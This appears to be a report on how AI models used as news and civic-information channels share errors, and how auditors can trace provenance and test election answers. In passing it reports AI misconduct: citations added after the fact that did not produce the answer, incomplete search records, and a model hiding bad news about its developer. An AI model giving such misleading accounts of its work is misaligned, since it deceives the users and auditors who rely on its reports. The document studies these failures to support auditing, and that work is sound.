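Small groups gain more easily from following the assistant, because a few independent judgements don't reliably cancel one another's errors. A committee of nine councillors who are each right 60 percent of the time reaches the right decision 73 percent of the time. If all nine follow the assistant, that rises to 90 percent, but any error the assistant makes becomes the committee's decision. If only three follow it and the other six judge for themselves, the committee is right 89 percent of the time, and the six can still outvote the three when the assistant is wrong.

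## Choosing channels that fail in different ways

In the election example, a shared cause of error mattered more than the number of assistants. So an extra channel helps most when its errors have different causes from the errors of existing channels. Choosing a product from another company doesn't guarantee this. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make aircraft and reactors safer by running several separately written programs side by side.

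### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The engineers' method was N-version programming. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

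Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities, in Virginia and California, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. All 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

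Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson identified all involved programs from both universities, so having different teachers gave the students little protection. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The students could make the same mistakes without copying, and their lists of the parts they had found hardest were surprisingly similar.

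Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may also contribute to shared failures, because it removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the same happens with AI models, the tests that companies run before a release would make each model more accurate, but its rivals would share a larger proportion of its remaining errors. That would fit the finding that more accurate models share more errors.

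The experiment covered one problem and short programs, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to others. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that a majority vote among three of the programs was still about ten times as reliable as a single program on average, though some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

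### Why hard questions produce shared failures

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained how programs can fail together even when nothing connects their programmers. The argument applies equally well to assistants. Let θ be a question's difficulty, meaning the share of all the assistants companies might have built that would get it wrong. We then pick two of these assistants at random.

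On one particular question, each assistant fails with probability θ. Since nothing connects them, both fail with probability θ × θ, or θ². Across all questions, the chance that both fail is the average of θ². The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often two assistants would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is positive whenever some questions are harder than others, which is nearly always, so the assistants will fail together more often than that.

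Suppose that two assistants are each wrong half the time on the same 10 percent of questions about local affairs, and 1 percent of the time on the rest. Each fails on 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 5.9 percent, of questions. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.059², or 0.35 percent, of questions. The actual figure is 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01², or 2.5 percent, about seven times as high. When one assistant is wrong, the question is probably a hard one, so the other is also wrong 43 percent of the time.

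Voting hardly reduces errors here, since a majority of three such assistants is wrong on 5.0 percent of questions, compared with 5.9 percent for one assistant and the 1.0 percent that independence predicts. Nearly all the remaining errors are on the hard questions, where a majority is no more likely to be right than wrong, however many assistants vote. Eckhardt and Lee show that where more than half of the possible versions of a program fail, adding versions makes the majority answer worse.

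Voters who want protection from AI models' joint errors need a channel that tends to err on different questions. That holds whether the models share flaws or merely face the same hard questions. This argument doesn't settle which explanation is right, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* proves that a sufficiently detailed account of difficulty can make any pattern of joint errors look independent.

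### Looking for different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to versions that people develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each question, θA or θB, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = (average θA) × (average θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same questions and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. When it is negative, the two methods can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent.

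Suppose a local reporter is also wrong 5.9 percent of the time, but none of the 10 percent of questions that are hard for the reporter are hard for the assistants. The reporter can easily read tables in a utility's report, for example, but has trouble comparing the laws of twenty countries. The reporter and an assistant will both be wrong on 0.11 percent of questions, about a third of the rate for independent errors and less than a twentieth of the rate for two assistants.

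Real pairs seldom have such complementary weaknesses. In the data that Littlewood and colleagues review, the covariance was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative only in a rather contrived experiment. They conclude that engineers have to measure independence rather than assume it. But different methods are useful even when the covariance isn't negative, because partly different weaknesses still reduce joint failures.

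A source can also be useful without being very accurate. A residents' newsletter might be wrong on 30 percent of questions, regardless of which ones assistants find hard. The newsletter and an assistant would both be wrong on 1.8 percent of questions, compared with 2.5 percent for two assistants, even though the second assistant would be wrong only a fifth as often as the newsletter. Another assistant would be the better addition only if the newsletter were wrong more than 43 percent of the time. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a very different method can be so unreliable that two versions built by the better method would fail together less often than one version built by each.

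Littlewood and Miller also proved a result about how a buyer can spread several products across methods. If five channels must come from three equally good methods, and one correct channel is enough to raise the alarm, using two methods twice and the third once is better than using one method three times and the other two once each. They found no such simple rule for majority votes among three versions.

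### Which measure of diversity to trust

Littlewood and colleagues distinguish three kinds of diversity: in how people build versions of a program, in the versions themselves, and in how the versions fail. Only the last kind protects anyone, but it is the hardest to measure.

A count of suppliers measures how people built the channels. Counting takes almost no effort, but Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers would have counted as 27 separate sources. Overlap in citations or wording compares the finished products, which is at best a weak guide to failures. Tieman and Markou's compression test predicted shared errors only loosely.

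How often two assistants disagree can be a misleading guide to whether they fail in different ways. Assistants with opposite political leanings often disagree, but both may still miss a solvent in a town's wells.

Error correlation is closer to what matters, but it depends on the mix of questions, as does any comparison with chance. If only 5 percent of the questions in the test above were hard, joint failures would halve to 1.3 percent. But that would be eleven times the rate expected if the assistants failed independently, up from seven times, even though the assistants hadn't changed. An auditor should therefore test subjects that local voters need to know about and report the joint failure rate itself, separately for easy and hard questions.

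### Five channels to add

Suppose a resident already uses ChatGPT and can add one more channel. The table ranks five options by how many shared causes of failure each would remove.

| Added channel | Flaw in one base model | Error that many models learned | Operator's hidden instruction | Missing or planted web page | Misleading original source | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local or offline source with its own evidence | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes |
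| Newsroom with its own reporters | Removes | Mostly | Removes | Mostly | If reporters look beyond the press release | If it prints or broadcasts |
| Open-weight or public-service model | Removes | Partly | Removes, if its instructions are public | If it searches elsewhere | No | If it runs on separate computers |
| Another company's assistant | Removes | Slightly | Removes | If it searches elsewhere | No | Sometimes |
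| Different search index with the same model | No | If the new pages correct it | No | Mostly | No | No |

**A local or offline source** could be an outside laboratory, a regulator's telephone line or a neighbour who has tested the tap water. It ranks highest only if its evidence is separate. A neighbour who was repeating an answer from ChatGPT would not reduce the reliance on AI models. Each of these sources also covers very few subjects, so a neighbour who has tested the water may have little useful to say about national tax policy.

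**A newsroom with its own reporters** covers far more subjects, can question the utility directly and, like India's regional-language papers, is close to events. But reporters are expensive, and City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources* reports that publishers expect their search traffic to fall by more than 40 percent over three years. If a newsroom saves money by having an AI assistant read the annual report, it loses much of the independence that made it worth adding.

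Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no company can change its instructions overnight. Hossain and colleagues found that small open-weight models made largely different errors from the leading models. But small models also make more errors, and large open-weight models may have learned the same mistakes as other models from the same web pages. A public-service model could come with published instructions and a careful selection of official records. However, if a government controlled it, people would be checking the government through the government's own channel, much as Chinese officials in 1960 relied on the party's grain figures.

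**Another company's assistant** is the easiest channel to add, and it would catch the omission when only one model skips a table. It helps much less with errors that many models share. A vote among 15 models did worse on Colombian law than the best single model. Adding copies of the same model helps even less, and the Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns organisations not to treat agreement between copies or closely related models as verification.

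**A different search index** removes the fewest causes, but it could be the best choice when the current index lacks a page, because another assistant using that index wouldn't find the page either. A resident who doesn't know which fault to expect gains more from the channels at the top of the table. Once the resident has identified the fault, they can choose a channel by that fault's column instead.

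People probably won't find channels that fail in different ways unless they look for them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes research showing that many models can be equally accurate on a task yet give conflicting answers about individual cases, but that ordinary training often fails to produce this variety unless developers aim for it. A public body could seek this variety by asking bidders to show which questions their product gets right that the body's current one gets wrong.

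### What competition and media law can change

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has begun to influence which channels residents can choose from. It estimates that Google handles more than 90 percent of British searches, according to The Tech Portal's *UK orders Google to change AI search rules* (2026). In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers opt out of Google's AI summaries without becoming less visible in its ordinary search results. It imposed the rule on 3 June, and most of it took effect on 3 December.

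The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* lets publishers control whether Google uses their pages to train its models or as evidence for answers. Google may not rank a publisher lower in its search results for opting out, or get the withheld pages from someone else. The second ban matters because a block doesn't always keep a publisher's pages out of AI answers. Perplexity cited the BBC despite its block, and Tobitt notes that Perplexity works with outside companies that crawl the web. From 3 March 2027, publishers must also be able to withhold individual pages from AI summaries.

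The rule could make British channels more independent or less so. A newspaper that opts out of the summaries still appears in the search results below them, so a reader would see both a summary and reporting that the summary didn't use. But few may scroll down to it. Thubron's *Google ordered to let publishers in UK opt out of AI search* cites a Pew finding that people are almost half as likely to click a link when a summary appears. If the most careful newspapers all opt out, the summaries could rely more on campaign pages, as can happen when newspapers block crawlers. Letting newspapers opt out page by page could make this worse, because a newspaper might withhold its investigations but not its recipes.

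The CMA presents the rule mainly as a way to strengthen publishers in negotiations with Google. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a House of Lords committee in July that the CMA was ready to work on payment for content if the rule didn't secure a fair exchange. Mann (2026) reports in *CMA imposes Google publisher AI opt-out* that Google must publish compliance reports every six months in the first year.

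None of this creates another search index. KGI, a policy institute at Georgetown University, argued in its *Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026) that the CMA's proposals would do little to give rival search engines the data, distribution or syndicated results they need. The CMA has since required Google to let people transfer their search histories to approved companies, and to rank results by objective criteria, including in AI features. It also consulted in September on a rule about users' choice of search service, and was still analysing the responses in late October.

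The European Union's Digital Services Act requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and media pluralism. Google's search engine has these duties, but a separate chatbot has them only if the European Commission designates it as a very large search engine or platform. Each company assesses its own service, so two companies could both comply without anyone checking whether they make the same mistakes. The European Media Freedom Act makes member states assess whether media mergers threaten pluralism. That test doesn't apply when two newspapers start using the same model, because they haven't merged.

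IPPR wants AI companies to pay for news and proposes a taskforce to help publishers license their work collectively. Payment could support reporters, who rank near the top of the table. But a collective licence that gave every assistant the same newspapers would make the assistants' sources more alike, though it would also make their answers more accurate. IPPR warns that licensing could shut out small and local publishers. It also proposes "nutrition labels" that would tell users how an assistant selects its news sources, which could at least show readers when two assistants depend on the same newspaper. Public money could fund local reporters directly, as long as the officials they report on can't withdraw it.

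### The costs of variety

Every weak channel adds false alarms. On yes-or-no questions, the assistant and the residents' newsletter would disagree 32 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for two assistants. The newsletter would be wrong in almost nine out of ten of these disagreements, so readers might soon ignore it, even when it was right about the water.

Engineers can accept many disagreements between programs when stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. A council whose sources disagree can similarly postpone a decision while someone tests the wells, but a voter at the polling station can't postpone the election.

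More channels also don't guarantee that any of them will carry a particular fact. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that, in hiring, nobody should expect without evidence that many different algorithms would leave far fewer people unemployed than one shared algorithm. A single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than many algorithms are, but many algorithms can still exclude the group's members for other reasons. In the town, one assistant might skip the table, another might fail to find the report, and the newspaper might have nobody on staff to read it. If five fully independent channels each missed 80 percent of such readings, about 33 percent of the readings would appear in none of them.

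*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a 2025 study by Gorecki and Hardt, is the broadest test of how much variety already exists among models. It compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. The study looked for monoculture, in which models behave so alike that a person rejected by one would be rejected by the others too, and for multiplicity, in which equally accurate models differ so much that a person's result depends on which one is used. It found some support for both. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and changing the prompt made even a single model's predictions somewhat more varied.

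This gives some reason to hope that a voter who asks elsewhere will get a different answer, but less reason to hope that the voter will know which answer to believe. The study also tested predictions about people, not questions about public affairs.

Offering a variety of channels can also sort people by politics. If a city recommended both Grok and GPT for balance because the two models had picked opposite candidates, many residents would probably use only the one they already agreed with. The city would do better to choose channels based on which facts they find and leave out. It could also print the regulator's latest reading and the current legal limit on every water bill, so that people see a second channel without having to choose it.

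## Recording where each claim came from

A resident who gets information through several channels can still mistake one source for many. For example, every reassuring report about the town's water might come from the utility's press release. A record of where each claim came from, called its provenance, shows how much of the agreement is based on separate evidence.

News outlets were publishing copies of the same articles long before AI assistants began summarising the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and matched 18.9 percent of them to an article from another outlet. In a sample of 150 matches, 52 were news agency stories, 40 were articles shared by outlets with the same owner, 22 were licensed from elsewhere and 8 were press releases. Most of the rest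 were false matches, such as identical login notices. The true share of copied news is probably higher, because this method misses reworded articles.

### Counting origins instead of links

An auditor can trace an answer in four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that could each be true or false separately. "The water is good and the utility has replaced its old pipes" contains two.
2. Open every page the answer cites for a claim, and discard any page that doesn't support it.
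3. Follow each remaining page back through its credits, links and quotations to the person who first observed the fact or the document that first recorded it.
4. Count the different origins for each claim, and note what each could have known.

If a trail goes cold, the auditor should record the origin as unknown and not count it as an extra one.

Suppose the town's last reporter asks three AI assistants about the tap water. All three say its quality was good last year, and together they give eight citations.

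| Assistant | Page cited | Where the page got the claim | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Utility's press release | The utility | Press release |
| A | Regional news site | Press release | Press release |
| A | Council's news page | Press release | Press release |
| B | Regional news site | Press release | Press release |
| B | Property website's guide to the town | Regional news site | Press release |
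| B | Regulator's website | Regulator's own samples | Regulator's samples |
| C | News aggregator | Regional news site | Press release |
| C | Charity's map of water quality | Regulator's website | Regulator's samples |

The eight citations lead to seven pages but only two origins. Six go back to the press release, which doesn't mention the solvent. The other two go back to samples that the regulator took from kitchen taps, independently of the utility, and tested only for bacteria and lead. So the eight citations contain no evidence about the solvent.

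Even two origins may not be independent, for instance if the utility chose which taps the regulator sampled. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes a way for AI systems to track claims that includes checking whether two chains share a narrator (anyone who passed the claim on), a model family or an original source. Checking model families is useful because a model that rewrote two separate reports could have made the same mistake in both. None of these checks would catch two sources that had secretly agreed to tell the same lie.

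Software can do only part of this work, and a person still has to trace the rest. Metales and colleagues' text matcher found 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. Another of their methods flags a later article if it adds few new names, dates or figures. It caught 91 percent of one model's rewrites, but only 17 percent of cases where two outlets had each worked from the same source in the ordinary way.

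Asking an assistant to weigh the reports may not help either. Metales and colleagues showed models false reports about invented people. A small model called phi4 accepted 21 percent of the claims after one report and 90 percent after three identical copies under different outlets' names. Telling it that the copies came from one story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when told this, rejected every false claim but also every true one. Newer models may do better, but an auditor should test them before relying on them.

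### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Checking that a page supports a claim takes time, and checking only that the link works is a poor substitute. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page. But the cited page supported the statement in only 39 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the model. Longer searches lowered this figure, which for GPT-5.4 fell from 79 percent when it could use its tools twice to 17 percent when it could use them 150 times.

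These results may understate how accurate the citations were. An AI model judged the citations and counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, so some citations may have failed because of statements they were never meant to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent, and one in which the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality. An auditor can't assume that either result applies to questions about local water.

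### Citations that did not produce the answer

A cited document can support an answer without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that supports the answer. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the answer didn't depend on the document.

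In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily such citations change. They gave a small model five passages and a question, and had it cite one passage for each sentence of its answer. Then they copied four words from the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

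The citation moved in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia result as roughly one citation in seven, though the combined rate for the three sets is closer to one in eight. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

This test measures how easily planted words can attract a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. A citation that stayed in place could also have been an afterthought. Commercial assistants are much larger than the models in this test and may behave differently. But the election tests also suggest that citations can mislead, since some models gave much the same advice with search switched off.

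Eight pages with separate origins would still be good evidence for a claim, whatever led the assistants to make it. But assistants that start from the same belief may cite only pages that agree with it, so the reporter should also search for evidence against the answer. An auditor with a test version of an assistant can remove a cited page and ask again to check whether the answer depended on it.

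### How many readers open the links

In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 countries and territories, only 9 percent of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4 percent of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. This means about 44 percent of those who use chatbots for news say they regularly click through. Because the 9 and 4 percent figures are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 37 to 53 percent.

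People may overstate how often they click through to sources. The most common reason for clicking is to get more detail, but chatbot users are more likely than users of search engines or social media to click to check the news or find out about its source. Opening one link is also only the first step in tracing a claim. A resident who stopped at the regional news site would think that a newsroom had confirmed the utility's claim.

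### What a signed record proves

Tracing a page to its origin is easier if the original file carries a record that nobody can change unnoticed. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The standard covers images, video, audio and documents.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of the laboratory's solvent reading. A camera that supports the standard records when and how it made the picture. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the picture changes. The camera then signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key. If the newspaper crops the picture, its editing program adds and signs a new record that includes the old one.

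A reader can open the picture in a program that recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. The program also checks that the signature is valid and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. The signature normally belongs to the device or software, and naming the photographer is optional.

A valid signature proves where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but not that its contents are true. The utility could validly sign its cheerful press release. As TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* points out, a signature also doesn't show what happened before the first signing. Signing protects better against forgery. If the factory's former owner published a fake laboratory report, it would lack the laboratory's signature. The missing signature would be a warning only if the laboratory normally signed its reports, because signing is voluntary and people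 can remove the records.

The protection ends when a model paraphrases the file, because the signed hash matches only the original report. The law firm PLMJ notes that ordinary text has nowhere to carry the record. The reader loses the signer's identity, the date and the edit history, and can't tell from the summary whether the model has changed a figure. If the assistant links to the signed original, the reader can at least check the summary against it.

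Some companies now watermark the text itself. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several words would fit equally well, a secret key determines which one the model uses. Anyone with the key can later test a text for the resulting pattern. A match shows that Claude was probably involved, but not where the claims came from. The watermark is weakest in short or factual passages, and a complete rewrite removes it.

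### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark their systems' output in a way that software can detect. This has applied to new systems since 2 August and to older ones since 2 December, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*.

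By the end of July, about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to the European Commission. The code calls for digitally signed records in files, and IPTC, which sets technical standards for news, says that only C2PA's standard meets the code's description. Signatories must also keep existing marks where technically feasible. But many chatbot answers are shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and the law firm Freshfields notes that text that short needs no watermark.

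California's rules also took effect on 2 August, but they require marks on images, video and audio, not text. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires large social networks and search engines to show users the provenance records attached to content, and bars them from knowingly removing those records. New cameras and phones must add such records by default from 2028.

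These marking rules mostly help people find out whether AI made something. They don't require an assistant to record where a claim came from. The European rules also exempt published text on matters of public interest from labelling if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. If the local paper's editor checked an AI summary of the utility's report and published it, the paper wouldn't have to tell readers that AI wrote the summary.

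Watermarks could help an auditor find hidden dependence on the same AI model. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers can apply to use Anthropic's detector. A media regulator could use it to test whether local newsletters had passed through Claude. The regulator would need other companies' detectors to find text from their models. Signatories to the European code have until 2 February 2027 to make those detectors work together.

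Platforms have gone further in labelling AI content than newsrooms have in signing their reporting. TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using signed records, watermarks and creators' labels, according to C2PA (2026). The news agency AFP tested signed photographs during the 2024 American election, but its trial system for video is not due until early 2027, as TV Technology's *AFP, Dalet To Collaborate On News Video Provenance, Authenticity* reports.

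Signed records can also endanger sources. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, describes a warning from the human rights group WITNESS that these records could identify someone who supplies footage anonymously. If a utility employee leaked a picture of the solvent reading, the newspaper would have to remove any identifying details from the picture's record before publishing it.

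### What assistants could disclose

An assistant's operator could make claims much easier to trace by disclosing how the product generated an answer. To help with this, the "nutrition labels" that IPPR proposes would have to name the base model, the search index, the publishers the company pays and those that block it. British users could then have learned why ChatGPT never cited the BBC. But a label for the whole product can't show that a particular answer was based on a press release.

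Publishing the system prompt, as xAI promised to do for Grok, would reveal any instruction in it to avoid or favour a subject. Outsiders would also need a way to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

The most informative record of where a claim came from would show what the assistant searched for, read and discarded. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined such records for about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. The records for Perplexity's models typically listed ten websites, and the answers cited five. Google's Gemini models cited none in 92 percent of their answers. The records for OpenAI's GPT-4o listed almost exactly the websites it cited. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had left out other pages the model read, partly because 7 percent of its citations didn't appear in the records. Companies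 have since replaced these models, but an incomplete record would be just as misleading today.

The table shows what each kind of disclosure could reveal about the failures in the town.

| Failure | Source label | Published system prompt | Search record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model skips the table | That the assistants share a model | Nothing | That the model opened the report but didn't mention the reading |
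| Models learned an outdated limit | Nothing | Nothing | That no assistant looked up the current limit |
| Annual report missing from the index | Which index the assistant uses | Nothing | That the search found only the press release |
| Instruction to rely on the utility | Nothing | The instruction, if someone sees the harm in it | That the assistant discarded the laboratory's result |
| Planted page declares the water clean | Nothing | Nothing | Which site supplied the claim |
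| Model hides bad news about its developer | That the developer owns the model | Nothing | That it read the bad news but left it out for some users |

The software that runs the search should produce this record, because a model's own account of its work can be wrong. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that the record should link each important claim to the evidence for it and keep any contradictions visible. From a list of actions alone, an auditor could see that the assistant had opened the regulator's page, but not which sentence relied on it.

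Few residents would read such a record, but a reporter or auditor could use it to start tracing at the third step instead of the first. A council can require these records in its contract for any assistant it buys. The council should store them without residents' names, since they show what people asked, and keep them long enough for someone to investigate an answer after an election.

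## Checking answers against evidence no model supplied

A record of an assistant's search can lead an auditor to a water utility's press release, but it can't show whether the water is safe. That takes independent evidence, such as a laboratory result. For a question about voting, the evidence could be a rule that an election clerk reads out over the telephone. An election authority that wants to check assistants' answers regularly needs good questions, a trustworthy answer key, people to grade the answers, and a way to warn the public about errors.

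### Choosing the questions and building the key

The questions should be ones voters ask. ISD consulted current and former election officials and wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten American states. Seven, on subjects such as registration and postal voting, were the same in every state, and eight were about the state's own rules or recent changes to them. ISD added five leading questions per state that contained false or misleading claims, such as claims about voting machines.

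An auditor should ask AI models about an important rule both directly and through broader questions, because people who have never heard of the rule can only ask the broader ones. Utah requires postal voters to write four identifying digits on their ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, only nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check.

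The auditor should finish the answer key before anyone sees the assistants' answers, because a fluent answer can influence what seems correct. ISD's researchers wrote their key from official websites, court cases and new laws. For the 2024 British election, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* took 100 questions with verifiable answers from sources including fact-checkers, news guides, parliament and the Electoral Commission.

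Official documents can mislead an auditor too. In Arizona, voters whose signatures don't match the records used to have five business days after a federal election to fix the problem. A temporary law changed this to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. Five of ISD's six models gave the old deadline in at least one language, and an auditor whose answer key came from the old law would have marked them correct. Someone should confirm each deadline with the office that enforces it and record who confirmed it and when.

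The answer key can also share a source with the answers. *Voters Are Using AI to Fact Check*, in the newsletter anchorchange, reports that ChatGPT drew on Democracy Works for voting information before the midterms. If an auditor built the key from Democracy Works' data, any mistake in the data would appear in both the key and ChatGPT's answers, and the auditor would mark those answers correct.

On many local subjects, no office publishes the answer, so reporters or inspectors have to collect the evidence. For the town with the tainted wells, the answer key would need an outside laboratory's reading and the regulator's current limit. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test that asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about that day's BBC news and used the reporting as the answer key. The best chatbots answered more than 90 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly,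 but their accuracy fell by more than a tenth when they had to write their own answers. Over 70 percent of the errors came from failures to find the right information rather than faulty reasoning.

### Asking as voters do

AI companies often object, as OpenAI did to Convovo's test, that auditors used a version for developers instead of the public one. Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says* describes a 2024 test in which more than 40 election officials, journalists and academics judged five models' answers about voting and found over half of them inaccurate. Meta and Google both made the same objection to that test.

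The same dispute arose before the 2026 midterms. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports an audit of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG had done part of its testing through the developer interface. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers with and without the developer interface and found them similar. Every audit that uses a developer interface should include such a comparison. ISD tested five of its six models through a developer interface and acknowledges that voters might see different answers in the apps.

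Follow-up questions can change the result here too. When NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, all five declined at first, but all except Gemini produced lists of candidates once NPR said the voter was in a hurry.

Auditors usually use new accounts, which have no saved memories of the user. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how such memories affect six models. In 3,000 trials, the models answered questions about the midterms from fixed search results while Hagar varied the memories. A stated preference for one publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points, with large differences between models.

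An auditor with a new account would have missed both effects. Hagar ran the models in open-source software to control their inputs, so the effects in commercial apps could be larger or smaller.

ISD rated 71 percent of English answers to its ordinary questions accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent of Spanish ones. Most of the difference came from omitted details, such as deadlines, so a test for false statements alone would have missed most of it.

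### Grading the answers

People should do the final grading, since a model might make the same mistake it is supposed to catch. For ordinary questions, ISD first had a model compare each answer with the key and list possible problems. Seven analysts then graded the answers by hand and regraded 300 of them to check their consistency. With this method, analysts may look less carefully at answers the model didn't flag. An auditor can measure this effect by having people grade a random share of answers without seeing the flags.

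Grades should reflect what would happen to a voter who followed the answer. ISD separated outdated and false answers from those that got the main point right but left out a step the voter needed. This work is practical on a small scale, since grading 300 answers takes 50 person-hours if two people each spend five minutes on every answer.

### How many answers to collect

If a fault affects 1 percent of answers, a randomly chosen answer has a 99 percent chance of missing it. The chance that n independent answers all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, this must be no more than 5 percent:

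0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The auditor therefore needs 299 answers. A good shortcut is to divide three by the share of answers affected.

| Share of answers affected | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This assumes that the graders recognise every faulty answer. If they notice only four in five, the auditor needs 373 answers instead of 299.

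It also assumes that the answers are independent, which repeated answers to one question usually aren't. The formula for the effective number of channels applies here too. If an auditor asks 30 questions ten times each, and errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers provide only as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent answers. Asking 300 different questions once each would reveal more about the assistant as a whole, while repeating a question shows how often two voters who ask it would get different answers.

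Seeing a fault once also doesn't show how common it is. Measuring an error rate of about 5 percent to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 460 independent answers.

### Faults aimed at one group or topic

A large random sample can still miss a fault that affects very few people. Suppose an assistant leaves out the solvent only when council staff ask about water. If council staff send 2 percent of all questions, and 1 percent of those are about water, the fault affects one answer in 5,000. An auditor would need nearly 15,000 random answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, but could find it with one question by posing as the councillor's aide and asking about the wells.

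It is hard to know which combinations of user, subject and language to test. Ten kinds of user, 12 subjects and two languages make 240 combinations. If a fault affects half the answers in one combination, collecting five answers for each combination, or 1,200 in total, would give a 97 percent chance of seeing it. If the fault affects only 1 percent of those answers, a 95 percent chance of seeing it would take 299 answers for each combination, or 71,760 in total.

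An audit will miss a fault if its sample leaves out the people the fault affects, however large the sample is. Volunteers who share answers from their own accounts can supply combinations that an auditor wouldn't have thought of, as 160 people did for Princeton's audit of ChatGPT. But sharing these answers reveals private information, and the volunteers may not include the few people a fault affects.

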